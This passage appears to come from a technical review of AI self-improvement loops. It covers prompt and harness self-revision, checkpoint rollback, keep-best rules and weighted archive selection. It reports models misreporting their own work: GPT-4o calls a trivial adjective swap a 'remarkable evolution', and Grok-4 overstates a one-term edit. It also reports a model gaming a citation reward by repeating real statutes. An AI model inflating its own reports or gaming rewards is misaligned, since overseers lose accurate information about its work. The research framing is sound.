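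Results varied more between models than between instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 72 percent of its drafts and stopped by itself in all nine of its runs. GPT-4o discarded less than 4 percent, and one of its runs was still going after 101 rewrites. Its fiftieth prompt kept the same eight sections as the forty-ninth and mostly swapped adjectives, changing "Enhanced" to "Unbounded", yet GPT-4o described the result as a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 likewise called its revision a genuine step forward after adding the words "health literacy" to a list.

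To test whether such changes had any effect, Stroganov took the models' own test questions and generated new answers under the old and new prompts. The same model judged each pair of answers without being told which prompt had produced which, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when their order was swapped. For GPT-4o, all 20 comparisons were ties. For GPT-5.1, the new prompt was worse in 8 comparisons and better in 3, with 7 ties. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 23 percent of the time, so it is only weak evidence of decline. The likely reason is length, because GPT-5.1's prompts grew from roughly 800 words to 2,400, and the judge repeatedly preferred the shorter, more focused answers that the older prompts produced.

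None of the 631 notes the models wrote about their changes mentioned that a single test conversation might give a misleading result by chance. A model that doesn't account for this noise can keep a useless edit because of one lucky answer.

Vague instructions add to the problem. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) followed four models through twelve turns of revision on ideas, code and maths, with 50 tasks in each area. Some prompts only asked the model to improve its work, while others named a goal, such as faster code. On ideas, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed most clearly. Less than 9 percent of the phrases in its final turn were new, even though its answers had grown much longer. On code, the two strongest models did best on their first turn, when Claude Sonnet 4 passed as many as 90 percent of the tests, but their scores often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. Under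 vague prompts, Claude's code grew more than fortyfold.

This collapse is probably worse than what would happen in a well-designed loop. After the first turn, the model saw only its previous output and the instruction to revise it, not the original task, so it could easily remove something the task required. The maths results also show that more rounds aren't harmful in themselves. When Javaji and colleagues asked for more detail on each step, accuracy, as judged by an AI grader, kept rising into the last turns and reached between 74 and 82 percent for three of the models.

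Over-engineered code can also become less secure. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) followed code through ten rounds of revision and found that later rounds introduced vulnerabilities at a higher rate than early ones, and that more complex code tended to have more vulnerabilities. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports that in experiments with GPT-4o, security got worse in 28.6 percent of cases even when the prompts explicitly asked the model to strengthen it.

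### Fewer edits that help

Even careful revisions become less likely to help as a loop goes on, because the easy problems tend to get fixed first. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had one model propose changes to the scaffold, or harness, around another model that planned trips. With a 9-billion-parameter planner, the first edit raised the score from 0.305 to 0.377. Four more rounds raised it only to 0.390, and each of the last four candidates scored below the version it would have replaced. Each of those four gaps was small enough to be noise, but none of the candidates showed any sign of further improvement.

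The remaining failures explain why. The share of runs that got stuck repeating themselves or used up their steps fell from 39 to 17 percent. A scaffold can help with these failures by giving clearer instructions on when and how to finish. The share that avoided these problems but produced a poor plan barely changed, from 27 to 25 percent. Improvement doesn't always level off this early. With a 4-billion-parameter planner, the loop accepted edits in 10 of 13 rounds and was still making useful gains in round 8.

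*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes a similar set of persistent failures on Terminal-Bench. The failed tasks require deep subject knowledge or depend on things outside the scaffold's control. Each round also gives the model more text to read, which can cancel out the remaining gains.

A score can also stay flat while many individual outcomes change. In an exploratory test on a legal classification task, *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found that each prompt revision changed the outcome on about 5.2 examples for a net gain of only 0.2, which implies about 2.7 examples fixed and 2.5 broken. When the reviser received a report of which examples its last edit had fixed or broken, it changed 3.1 outcomes per round for a net gain of 0.3. The report roughly halved the number of examples broken but also reduced the number fixed, so the net gain barely changed.

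### The cost of accepting every edit

Suppose that 20 percent of edits raise the score by 2 points and the other 80 percent lower it by 1. Accepting every edit changes the score by

0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 points a round

on average. A perfect selector would accept only the helpful edits and gain 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points a round. After 20 rounds, the two loops would be 16 points apart on average, even though they drew their edits from the same source. Luck rarely rescues the loop that accepts everything: it has only about a 9 percent chance of finishing those 20 rounds above where it started.

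With these effect sizes, accepting every edit improves performance on average as long as more than a third of edits help. That may well be true early in a loop. Suppose 60 percent of edits help in the first round, and the share falls by 5 percentage points each round as the easy problems disappear. The average results are then as follows.

| After round | Accept every edit | Perfect selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
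| 3 | +1.95 | +3.3 |
| 6 | +2.55 | +5.7 |
| 9 | +1.80 | +7.2 |
| 12 | −0.30 | +7.8 |

The loop that accepts every revision improves for six rounds, then declines and ends below its starting point, even though the reviser and the rule stay the same. With perfect selection, improvement slows but performance never falls. Real loops can't select perfectly because their scores are noisy, and real edits interact with each other, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

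In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), a model repeatedly rewrote its own scaffold, starting from a 49-line program. The loop accepted almost every new version, because a version only had to run and pass a few formal checks, and its score was not compared with the old one's. After five rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol had gained about 5 points on held-out tasks, averaged over three runs, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna had lost 9.

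Most of Luna's loss came from a first-round edit that made its scaffold delete earlier messages, including the user's requests, to keep long conversations within the model's input limit. Runs grew longer because the model had lost information it needed. Luna treated this as pointless repetition and cut the retained history further over the next three rounds, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Each revision responded to real feedback but made the original mistake worse. Going back to the starting program would have recovered the 9 points.

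After its earlier success, Sol made a single edit that hurt performance. Xu continued that loop for two more rounds on a new kind of task, and Sol's last edit added a rule that made one category of tasks in the GAIA2 benchmark impossible to complete. The GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38. Sol had rerun 20 older tasks before making the edit, but none came from that category.

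## Training in segments and returning to the best checkpoint

To apply the keep-best rule to a long training run, a developer can divide the run into *segments*, stretches of training after which the loop scores its candidates and settles where to start next. The procedure has six steps:

1. Score the starting model and save it as the best checkpoint so far.
2. Train for one segment, saving a checkpoint at one or more points along the way.
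3. Score the saved checkpoints on the validation set, under the same conditions each time.
4. If one of them beats the best score so far, make it the new best checkpoint.
5. If the segment ended below the best score, restore the best checkpoint. Otherwise continue from the end of the segment.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out or several segments bring no improvement, then deploy the best checkpoint.

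*Learning When to Refine* (2026) uses the smallest version of this method, with one candidate per segment. It trains a policy that decides when a fast approximate physics solver should use extra computation. After each training cycle, the loop runs the old and new policies on the same held-out simulations and restores the old weights unless the new policy has a lower average error. The simulations must run in full because a policy can match its training targets and still do badly once its own decisions change the situations it faces. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) applies the same rule to general models, scoring each candidate and its parent on the same validation tasks.

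### A best score that cannot fall

Write B_t for the best score after segment t, and s_t for the highest score among that segment's checkpoints. Step 4 sets

B_t = max(B_{t−1}, s_t) ≥ B_{t−1}.

That line takes a maximum, which is never smaller than either of its terms, so the best score cannot fall, however badly a segment goes. Step 1 ensures that the best score is also never below the original model's.

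The proof assumes nothing about the model, the training method or the task, so its guarantee is weak. Even a loop that never improves satisfies it. The guarantee also applies only to the measured score. Suppose the best checkpoint has a true quality of 63 percent and scored 64. A new checkpoint with a true quality of 60 percent gets a lucky set of tasks and scores 66. The loop keeps the new checkpoint, so the best score rises by 2 points while the model's true quality falls by 3.

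### What to restore besides the weights

Returning a training run to an earlier state requires restoring more than the weights. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also restore the optimizer state, the learning-rate schedule state and the step counter.

The optimizer is the part of the training program that uses gradients (the directions in which the weights should move) to update the weights. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps a running average of recent gradients. If a developer restores the weights but not this average, the first updates push the restored model in the direction of the discarded segment. With the usual setting, each step keeps 90 percent of the old average, so about a third of that push remains after ten steps.

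The learning-rate schedule sets the size of each update, which usually shrinks as training goes on. A restored model on a later part of the schedule would learn more slowly than it did the first time. The step counter determines when the run ends. Because Hu and colleagues restore it, discarded steps don't count toward the 3,000 they want to keep. A second counter, which they never turn back, tracks the total compute used.

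Some runs need to save other items too. *LayerCheck* (2026) lists the training configuration and the random-number generator among the contents of a checkpoint. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) adds the position in the training data, without which a resumed run may repeat some examples and skip others. The system in *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which lets AI agents supervise a reinforcement learning run, also restores the state of the process that generates the model's attempts. One 14.7-day run on coding tasks used saved checkpoints to recover from 11 failures.

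Much of this list comes from crash recovery, where the goal is to resume as if nothing had happened. After a bad segment, though, a developer who rolls back also has to change something. If they restored everything, including the random number state, and the hardware behaved identically, the next segment would repeat the failed one exactly.

Hu and colleagues change the reward as they train an 8-billion-parameter model on Chinese legal cases. They use a main reward tied to the final evaluation and six auxiliary rewards, which are active one at a time. One auxiliary reward, for example, checks the format of the output, and another checks that the cited statutes exist. When an auxiliary reward stops helping, the loop switches it off, restores the best checkpoint from the period when it was active, and switches on the next one. The loop deliberately does not restore the rewards' on-off settings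 along with the checkpoint, because that would reactivate the reward it had just dropped and repeat the same stretch of training.

A loop should also keep its record of what failed. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026), a system that builds small models for phones, gives its planning agent a list of every attempt and whether the loop kept it, along with what has failed since the last improvement. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) applies the same idea to agents working on long tasks. It returns the agent's surroundings to an earlier state but keeps the agent's notes on the failure and a count of how often it has returned to each point. Tang and colleagues label every position in training with both a run and a step number, because after a rollback two quite different models can both be at step 1,200.

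Some shortcuts used in crash recovery don't suit rollback. To reduce the time spent on saving, LayerCheck saves a model's layers at different times and restores each layer from its latest copy. The restored model may continue training well, but nobody has scored that combination of layers, so the keep-best guarantee doesn't cover it.

Hu and colleagues tested how much their rollback contributes. The full method scored 0.7786 on a benchmark of legal judgments. When they dropped unhelpful rewards but continued from the latest weights, it scored 0.7718. The difference of 0.0068 is more than half of what the reinforcement learning stage added, but it may be partly luck. In a separate experiment, they trained five models that differed only in the order of the six rewards, and the final scores varied by up to 0.0064.

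A second test shows why the loop should not use the training reward to decide when to roll back. Hu and colleagues trained one model with the reward for authentic statutes switched on throughout. That reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934, while the score for applying the right statutes barely moved, from 0.667 to 0.669. The model had learned to cite real statutes repeatedly, which lowered the share of invented ones, and its citations per answer went from about 3 to more than 12. A rollback rule based on this reward would not have triggered. The full method uses a separate development score instead. Under the full method, citations rose only to about 4 and the statute score reached 0.681, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of rolling back from the effect of dropping the reward.

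### How long a segment should be

If a segment is too long and the loop scores only its end, the model can improve and get worse again without anyone noticing. Lin's 200-step run peaked around step 50 and ended near zero. If the whole run had been one segment, the loop would have missed the peak and rolled back to the original model.

If segments are too short, the real change in performance is small compared with the noise in the scores. Suppose a model that solves about half its tasks gains 1 percentage point every 20 steps, and each evaluation uses a fresh set of 400 tasks. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points. After a 20-step segment, the improved model would score below the old one 39 percent of the time, and the loop would discard real progress. After a 100-step segment, this would happen only 8 percent of the time, but each rollback would discard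 five times as much training.

If the total number of test episodes is fixed, scoring more often makes each score less precise. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the interval between evaluations and the number of test episodes in each as separate settings. Halving the interval doubles the number of evaluations, so each one gets half as many episodes and its standard error grows by about 41 percent. The method also fixes the starting situations of the test episodes before learning begins, so that no policy scores higher just because it drew easier ones.

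*Belayer* (2026), which deals with crash recovery, notes that frequent checkpoints slow down a run even when nothing goes wrong, while sparse ones leave more work to redo after a failure. Copying weights still takes few resources compared with a thorough evaluation, so a loop can save checkpoints more often than it scores them and go back later to those around an interesting point.

A loop can also score the model more often than it decides whether to roll back. Hu and colleagues score the model every 100 steps, but they drop a reward and roll back only when the best score has risen by less than 0.0005 over four evaluations, so a single low score does not trigger a rollback. Because they wait for four evaluations, each rollback can discard up to 400 steps. With six auxiliary rewards, a run can repeat up to 2,400 steps in addition to the 3,000 it keeps, which is up to 1.8 times the training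 steps of an ordinary run, not counting evaluations.

Their loop saves a little computation by reusing a restored checkpoint's stored score instead of testing the checkpoint again. But if that score was high by luck, later checkpoints have to beat a score that overstates how well the restored model performs.

### Restarting from the peak in a chain of short runs

Lin tested whether rollback helps when many short training runs, which the paper calls campaigns, follow one another. Lin began with a restart test, training the checkpoints saved at steps 50, 100 and 150 of the 200-step run for 20 more steps each.

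| Copy saved at | First reading | Last reading | Average over the 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 50 (peak) | 63% | 81% | 27% |
| Step 100 | 31% | 77% | 31% |
| Step 150 | 41% | 0% | 24% |

The averages provide little evidence that the peak was a better place to restart. They lie within 7 points of each other, and the step-100 copy, which had supposedly begun to degrade, has the highest. Lin concludes from the last readings that the choice of checkpoint matters enormously and that the step-150 copy could not recover, but single readings in this run are very noisy, so the averages deserve more weight.

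The main experiment chained ten campaigns of up to 20 steps, using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Most chains used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes an answer more likely in proportion to its reward. In the naive chains, each campaign started where the previous one ended. Lin compared these chains with three alternatives.

The first starts the next campaign from the peak checkpoint and sets its length to the peak step plus 3, with a minimum of 8 steps and a maximum of 20. If the best reading came at step 9, the next campaign starts from the step-9 weights and runs for 12 steps.

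A memory-and-gate method, which Lin calls CARE, also carries the peak checkpoint forward. After each campaign, it divides the last reading by the peak reading. It then uses this ratio and its record of earlier campaigns to decide whether to repeat the strategy, try a shorter campaign, or reject the strategy and return to the original settings. It also adjusts its threshold for what counts as a collapse when its predictions are wrong.

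The remaining alternative keeps the chaining but replaces REINFORCE with GRPO, the group-based method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The table shows pass@1 at the end of the last campaign. Each chain used a different random seed.

| Model | Update rule | Chaining method | Final pass@1 | 95% interval | Chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B | REINFORCE | Naive | 4.9% | 2.1 to 9.5 | 5 |
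| 3B | REINFORCE | Memory and gate | 9.5% | 6.3 to 12.7 | 5 |
| 7B | REINFORCE | Naive | 11.8% | 5.2 to 18.3 | 5 |
| 7B | REINFORCE | Memory and gate | 13.8% | 2.8 to 27.3 | 5 |
| 7B | REINFORCE | Peak plus 3 | 22.2% | 14.1 to 28.0 | 3 |
| 7B | GRPO | Naive | 20.7% | 15.7 to 25.1 | 5 |
| 7B | GRPO | Memory and gate | 20.4% | 10.9 to 28.6 | 5 |
| 7B | GRPO | Peak plus 3 | 17.0% | 0.0 to 28.1 | 3 |

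With the larger model and REINFORCE, the peak-plus-3 rule reached nearly double the final score of naive chaining. This is the paper's most encouraging result for rollback, but it comes from only three chains. Lin calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the observed chains, and with three chains, a 95 percent interval runs from the lowest result to the highest. So one of the three chains ended at 14.1 percent, well inside the interval for naive chaining.

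Results from only a few chains can change quickly as more are run. After three chains with the 7B model, the memory-and-gate method appeared to beat naive chaining by 14.1 points. After two more chains, the advantage fell to 2 points, because most of it had come from a single strong chain.

With the 3B model, the memory-and-gate method did better in four of five matched pairs, by 11.1, 10.2, 1.7 and 1.7 points, and worse in one, by 1.6. (The peak-plus-3 rule averaged 8.2 percent at this size, also over five chains.) Lin's resampling interval for the average advantage runs from 0.4 to 8.9 points, which excludes zero, but resampling tends to give intervals that are too narrow with only five values. A standard t-interval for the same differences runs from −2.4 to 11.7, which includes zero, so the advantage is plausible but not established.

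GRPO and a random search over learning rates and KL penalties both did about as well as the peak-plus-3 rule without restoring any checkpoints. The random search averaged 20.1 percent over three chains. GRPO's campaigns ended a little higher, but it reduced the average drop from peak to end within a campaign by only about 1 point. With the 3B model, GRPO reached only 6.8 percent, so it is not a general substitute for rollback.

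It isn't clear that any of this training helped. Lin reports a score of 25.0 percent for the untrained 7B model, higher than every average in the table. If the scores are comparable, a keep-best rule that had included the starting model might have returned it unchanged. But the scores depend heavily on the test set. In shorter chains of five campaigns with the 7B model, naive chaining scored 12.3 percent and the memory-and-gate method scored 20.0. On another set of Python problems, naive chaining did better, scoring 41.5 percent against 26.8 for the memory-and-gate method.

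### Two results for the same rollback rule

The peak-plus-3 rule changes both the starting checkpoint and the length of the campaign. Lin ran a cleaner test of rollback that carried the peak checkpoint forward and changed nothing else, but the results conflicted. After three campaigns on Python problems, this version ended at 0.4 percent, compared with 24.2 percent for naive chaining. After ten campaigns, it ended at 25.9 percent, above every average in the table.

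Neither figure is strong evidence. The 25.9 percent comes from a single chain. The 0.4 percent is an average over three seeds with a reported spread of 0.0, while every other method in that test varied by at least 2.5 points between seeds. Three independent training runs are unlikely to agree that closely, so a technical fault or one result counted three times seems more likely than three identical collapses. In the same test on C++ problems, restarting from the peak scored 18.8 percent and naive chaining scored 16.6, a difference much smaller than the spread between seeds.

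The savings from shorter campaigns are uncertain too. Lin reports about 51 training steps for a whole peak-plus-3 chain in one place and about 11 steps per campaign in another. The 51-step figure can't be right if every campaign runs for at least 8 steps, since a chain of ten campaigns would then take at least 80. The 11-step figure agrees better with the reported 22 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) per chain, compared with 40 for naive chaining.

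### When the fall comes in a single step

According to Lin, the memory-and-gate method had weak 7B results because it checks a campaign only after the campaign has ended. In the naive 7B chains, the score first dropped below 30 percent of its peak at about step 17 of 20, on average. The largest drop between two consecutive steps accounted for 78 percent of the fall from peak to end. If a collapse takes one step, a check at the end of the segment finds it only after it has happened, and a rule that waits for a gradual decline gives no warning.

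The harm from a late check depends on which checkpoints the loop has saved. If it saved one at the peak, it can restore that checkpoint and lose only the later steps. If it saved only the final weights of each segment, it can't recover the peak and can at best go back a whole segment. Saving checkpoints frequently therefore makes a late check much less harmful, even if the loop scores most of them afterwards.

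Lin's 78 percent figure is weaker evidence for sudden collapses than it seems, because noise alone could produce a similar figure. In a series of noisy readings with no trend, the highest reading is usually followed by an ordinary one, so the largest single-step drop would be about as big as the whole fall from peak to end.

One chain that combined GRPO with the peak-plus-3 rule collapsed late. It looked healthy through nine campaigns, ending the seventh at 64.8 percent and the next two at 33 to 34 percent, but the tenth peaked at 35 percent and ended at zero. Because of this chain, the combination averages only 17.0 percent in the table, below GRPO alone. The other two chains ended about 3 and 4 points above their GRPO counterparts.

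However, the zero is the score of the last weights, which a developer following step 6 of the procedure would not deploy. The peak checkpoint of the tenth campaign and the checkpoint that had scored 64.8 percent were both available. Lin's measure is a fair way to judge how well a chain keeps going, but it leaves out the final return to the best checkpoint, so it understates the benefit of rollback for someone who needs one good model at the end.

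Lin also simulated a rule that checks each step and stops a campaign after three consecutive declines of more than 2 points. The rule would have reached 34.2 percent on the recorded naive 7B chains. That figure is the peak score, selected because it was high, whereas the 22.2 percent from the real peak-plus-3 runs is the score at the end of the last campaign. The simulated result is therefore better read as an optimistic upper bound than as a forecast.

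### Rolling back the data

When training is short, a loop can restore an earlier dataset instead of earlier weights. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent adapts small language models to a single task, such as sorting customer messages by intent. The agent builds a dataset, trains a model on it, studies the remaining errors and revises the dataset or the training settings. Each training run takes 2 to 30 minutes, so the agent can start from the original base model every time.

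The agent uses fixed score thresholds to decide what to do next. Below 80 percent, it rebuilds the dataset. Between 80 and 95 percent, it keeps the data and adjusts the training settings. Above 95 percent, it adds two or three examples for each remaining type of error. If the score drops at all from the previous round, the agent skips these steps and returns to the previous dataset and settings.

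Atreja and colleagues prefer returning to the best checkpoint over repairing the new version, because they think self-improvement loops stall mainly when fixes accumulate and each one introduces new errors. GPT-5.6 Luna's repeated cuts to its own conversation history in Xu's experiment were an example of this.

Starting from the base model simplifies the restoration described earlier because no old momentum or half-finished schedule carries over, and the current dataset and settings account for the model's behaviour. *Mobile AI Factory* also restarts from the base model and concludes that a rollback exactly restores the earlier behaviour. Exact restoration requires keeping the earlier trained weights or fixing every random choice, since two training runs on the same data can produce slightly different models.

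On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Pioneer Agent's score rose from 5.3 to 72.6 percent by the sixth of eleven attempts. The last five attempts scored lower, and the agent discarded them. On a task of recognizing what users want, the first retrained model raised accuracy from 84.9 to 99.3 percent. The second scored 98.5 percent, so the agent went back to the first. A drop that small might be luck, since it would be only four answers on a test of 500 messages, but when the score is this high, little is lost by wrongly rejecting a new model.

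For models already in use, the agent also tests each candidate on examples that the deployed model got right, and rejects any candidate that gets more than two of them wrong. A candidate that reaches the target score must also pass the same check on the evaluation set from the preceding checkpoint. Performance can still decline if the loop draws a new set of examples each round, because a model can lose two old abilities per round and still pass. Atreja and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe it as a ratchet that keeps performance from ever declining across rounds.

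In seven simulated deployments, the agent received logs in which a growing share of the examples would teach the model something wrong. On grade-school maths, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 75.9 percent to 77.6, 79.1 and then 81.2 percent over three rounds of new logs. A comparison model that trained on everything without rollback fell from 71.6 to 62.6 percent, then rose slightly to 63.3 and 64.7 percent.

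Atreja and colleagues note that the agent's curve is "monotone or flat by design", since the system keeps the previous model whenever a new one scores lower. The absence of a decline is therefore not evidence in itself, though the size of the rise is. The gap between the two curves does not measure the value of rollback, because the agent also filtered out harmful examples. In a separate test where every method received correct labels, the agent's filtered data gave 72.2 percent and the unfiltered data about 64, so data selection alone can explain a good part of the gap.

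### Old weights with new data

The training loop in *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) discards the newer weights but keeps all the data the newer models produced, unlike Pioneer Agent, which discards the data that led to a worse model. Larchenko trained a policy for a two-armed robot to fold clothes, starting in simulation. One machine trained the policy continuously while others used its latest checkpoint to fold simulated garments, and each attempt became new training data.

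Larchenko periodically returned to a checkpoint that was a few days old and trained it on all the data gathered since, including attempts by the later checkpoints it replaced. Larchenko did this three times during the simulation round and once while preparing for real robots. The reason for switching was that the policy had settled into fixed behaviors and stopped improving, whether or not its score had fallen. The older checkpoint would often have been weaker than the one it replaced at the time of the switch.

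In Larchenko's explanation, a continuously trained policy develops together with its data. It trains on each small batch of attempts soon after producing it, and both can drift into the same narrow set of movements. An older policy trains on several days of varied attempts at once and has not yet acquired the newer habits. The system reduces each batch's weight by 2 percent per training iteration, down to a minimum, so recent attempts still count for more after the rollback. Larchenko adds that Physical Intelligence's robot model π*0.6 is trained with a more systematic version of this method, in which every iteration restarts from the same baseline checkpoint.

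The entry folded 79.6 percent of garments successfully in the simulation round, beating 61 other teams, and came second in the final with real robots. How much the rollbacks contributed is unknown. Larchenko says that they reliably got the policy unstuck, but also that the project was an engineering effort under competition pressure, with little formal comparison of its parts. Restarting from old weights on new data departs from step 5 of the procedure, which restores the best checkpoint, but that checkpoint can still be saved for deployment.

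## Choosing among earlier candidates by weight

When a segment ends below the best score, step 5 of the procedure restores the best checkpoint. The alternative is to draw a candidate from an archive of earlier ones, with weighted probabilities. Some training then starts from weaker candidates, but the loop can leave a version that no longer leads to improvements.

### When the best version is a poor place to restart

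The best version may be one that no single edit can improve. Suppose a coding agent's best version reads whole files at once, and its prompts assume that it does. Changing only the file reader or only the prompts creates a mismatch that lowers the score, even though changing both would raise it. A loop that always returns to this version will keep rejecting edits. A weaker version whose prompts say nothing about files may be easier to improve.

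The top-scoring version may also rank first by luck. In an earlier example, a checkpoint with a true quality of 60 percent scored 66, and one with a true quality of 63 scored 64. A loop that always restarts from the top scorer will return to the worse checkpoint until another one scores above 66.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* that a model shown the best known solution may not explore very different approaches, which could do better given enough computation.

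### Turning scores into probabilities

The simplest rule makes the probability of drawing candidate i proportional to its score s_i:

p_i = s_i / Σ_j s_j.

This rule barely separates good candidates from one another. If two candidates score 0.70 and 0.80, their chances of being chosen are 47 and 53 percent. Adding a constant to every score also changes these chances, and the rule fails if scores can be negative.

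A rank-based rule uses only the order of the candidates. In the linear version, with N candidates and rank r_i counted from 0 for the best,

p_i = (N − r_i) / Σ_j (N − r_j).

Under this rule, one unusually high score can't dominate the selection, but a large lead counts no more than a tiny one. However large the archive, the best candidate gets less than twice an even share of the draws. It gets 40 percent in an archive of 4 candidates and 2 percent in an archive of 100.

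Softmax lets the developer decide how much a lead should count:

p_i = e^(s_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_j/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly selection favors high scores. As τ approaches zero, the loop always picks the top scorer, and as τ grows, all candidates become equally likely. For scores of 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.40 and a temperature of 0.1, the exponentials are e³ = 20.1, e⁶ = 403.4, e⁸ = 2,981.0 and e⁴ = 54.6. Dividing each by their sum, 3,459, gives the probabilities in the fourth column below.

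| Score | Proportional | Linear rank | Softmax, τ = 0.1 | Softmax, τ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 14% | 10% | 0.6% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 29% | 30% | 11.7% | 26% |
| 0.80 | 38% | 40% | 86.2% | 51% |
| 0.40 | 19% | 20% | 1.6% | 13% |

Under softmax, the relative odds of choosing two candidates at a given temperature depend only on the difference between their scores. A lead of 0.20 makes a candidate 7.4 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 0.1 and about twice as likely at 0.3.

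The temperature also determines how much luck matters. With 100 tasks, a score near 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.05. A lucky error of that size multiplies a candidate's weight by 1.2 at a temperature of 0.3, by 1.6 at 0.1 and by 148 at 0.01. A temperature well below the noise in the scores therefore selects mostly for luck. At a temperature of 0.1, the checkpoints that scored 66 and 64 would split the draws between them 55 to 45, so the better checkpoint, which scored 64, would still get nearly half.

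### Favoring candidates the loop has rarely tried

None of these rules takes account of what happened when the loop last tried a candidate. If twenty segments from the top scorer have led nowhere, it keeps the same weight for the next draw. The Darwin Gödel Machine corrects this by dividing each agent's weight according to the number of children it already has. Zhang and colleagues define the weight of agent i as

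w_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a_i − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n_i),

where a_i is the share of tasks the agent solves and n_i is the number of its children that can still edit code. The probability of drawing the agent is w_i divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents with perfect scores are left out because they have no failures to learn from on the benchmark.

The first factor is an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at 50 percent. Well below the midpoint it behaves like softmax with a temperature of 0.1, and well above it levels off, so an agent scoring 90 percent gets only 3 percent more weight than one scoring 80 percent. If none of the four candidates in the table has any children, their probabilities are about 6, 35, 46 and 13 percent. Once the top scorer has three working children, its weight falls to a quarter of its earlier value, and the probabilities become about 9, 54, 18 and 20 percent, making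 the 0.60 candidate the most likely choice.

Because n_i counts only working children, a parent whose edits keep breaking the agent loses no weight. Such edits are common. In the SWE-bench run, only 51 percent of the agents produced could still edit code. The count also ignores how good the working children are, so an agent with five excellent children loses as much weight as one with five poor ones. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the system, describes a similar rule as favoring agents that generate strong descendants, but counting children does not do this by itself. The paper also includes preliminary experiments in which the system improves its own selection rule, though its main experiments keep the rule fixed.

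PUCT, a rule from game-playing search programs, uses both the results and the number of earlier attempts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues give each candidate s the value

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the highest score among the candidates produced from s, or the score of s if the loop has not yet started an attempt from it. P(s) is the linear rank probability defined above, T is the total number of attempts so far, and n(s) is the number of attempts that started from s or any of its descendants. The constant c sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried candidates. The loop then selects the candidates with the highest PUCT values, without a random draw.

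*Alpha-RTL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses PUCT to choose which hardware design a model should revise next. It multiplies the exploration bonus by the range of scores in the archive, so the same constant c works whether scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. It also never puts a parent and its direct child in the same batch, which keeps one lineage from taking every place.

With the same four candidates, c = 1 and a score range of 0.5, the 0.80 candidate starts with a value of 1.00 and the 0.60 candidate with 0.75. If the loop tries the 0.80 candidate twice and the best result scores 0.70, that candidate's value drops to 0.82, and a larger bonus raises the value of the untried 0.60 candidate to 0.86. The loop therefore tries the 0.60 candidate next. (For simplicity, this example leaves the new results out of the archive.)

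Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the highest child score instead of the average because they need only one excellent solution. This works well when scores are precise, such as a program's running time. But when each score comes from a few dozen pass-or-fail tasks, the highest of many scores is likely to include a good deal of luck.

### Combining weighted draws with training segments

Weighted selection fits into the segment procedure with one change, in how the loop picks its starting point:

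1. Score the starting model and put it in the archive.
2. Draw a candidate from the archive by weight.
3. Restore it, along with its optimizer state, and train for one segment.
4. Score the resulting checkpoints under the same conditions as before.
5. Add them to the archive with their scores, and update the number of attempts made from their parent.
6. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, then deploy the highest-scoring candidate in the archive.

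The deployed version's measured score again can't fall, wherever each segment starts, because it is the maximum over a set that only grows. Suppose the loop draws the 0.40 candidate and the segment ends at 0.35. The archive gains a weak fifth member, and the version to deploy still scores 0.80. The next segment might start from the 0.60 candidate and reach 0.72, and the one after that might start from the 0.72 candidate and reach 0.84. The deployed version changes only at that point, and both segments that led to the improvement started below the best score. If the archive has a size limit, the guarantee holds only if the loop never deletes the top scorer.

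The guarantee covers the deployed version, so the cost of weighted selection is slower progress in cases where the best candidate really is the best place to start. Suppose only one of the four candidates can lead to a new best score, and each segment from it has a 5 percent chance of doing so. If the probabilities stay fixed, these are the chances of finding the improvement within 20 segments:

| Selection rule | Improvement reachable only from the 0.80 candidate | Only from the 0.60 candidate |
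| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the best | 64% | 0% |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 59% | 11% |
| Softmax, τ = 0.3 | 40% | 23% |
| All equally likely | 22% | 22% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the loop loses 5 points in the first case and gains 11 in the second. At 0.3, it loses 24 and gains 23, which is worthwhile only if the top scorer is a dead end about as often as it is productive. A developer can't know this in advance, but a long run of failures to improve on the top scorer is evidence that it is a dead end, and the rules that count attempts use that evidence.

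Storage is a practical obstacle. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so an archive of 80 checkpoints needs about 1.3 terabytes, without optimizer states. Eighty versions of a prompt or a small program take almost no space, which may be one reason researchers have mostly tried weighted archives on text and code.

### What the archive and the weights each contributed

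The Darwin Gödel Machine follows the same steps, with a code edit in place of a training segment. The model that runs the agent stays frozen. Besides the rise from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues report that the best agent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, solved 38.0 percent of the 50 tasks used in the search, up from 14.0 percent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the rise was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

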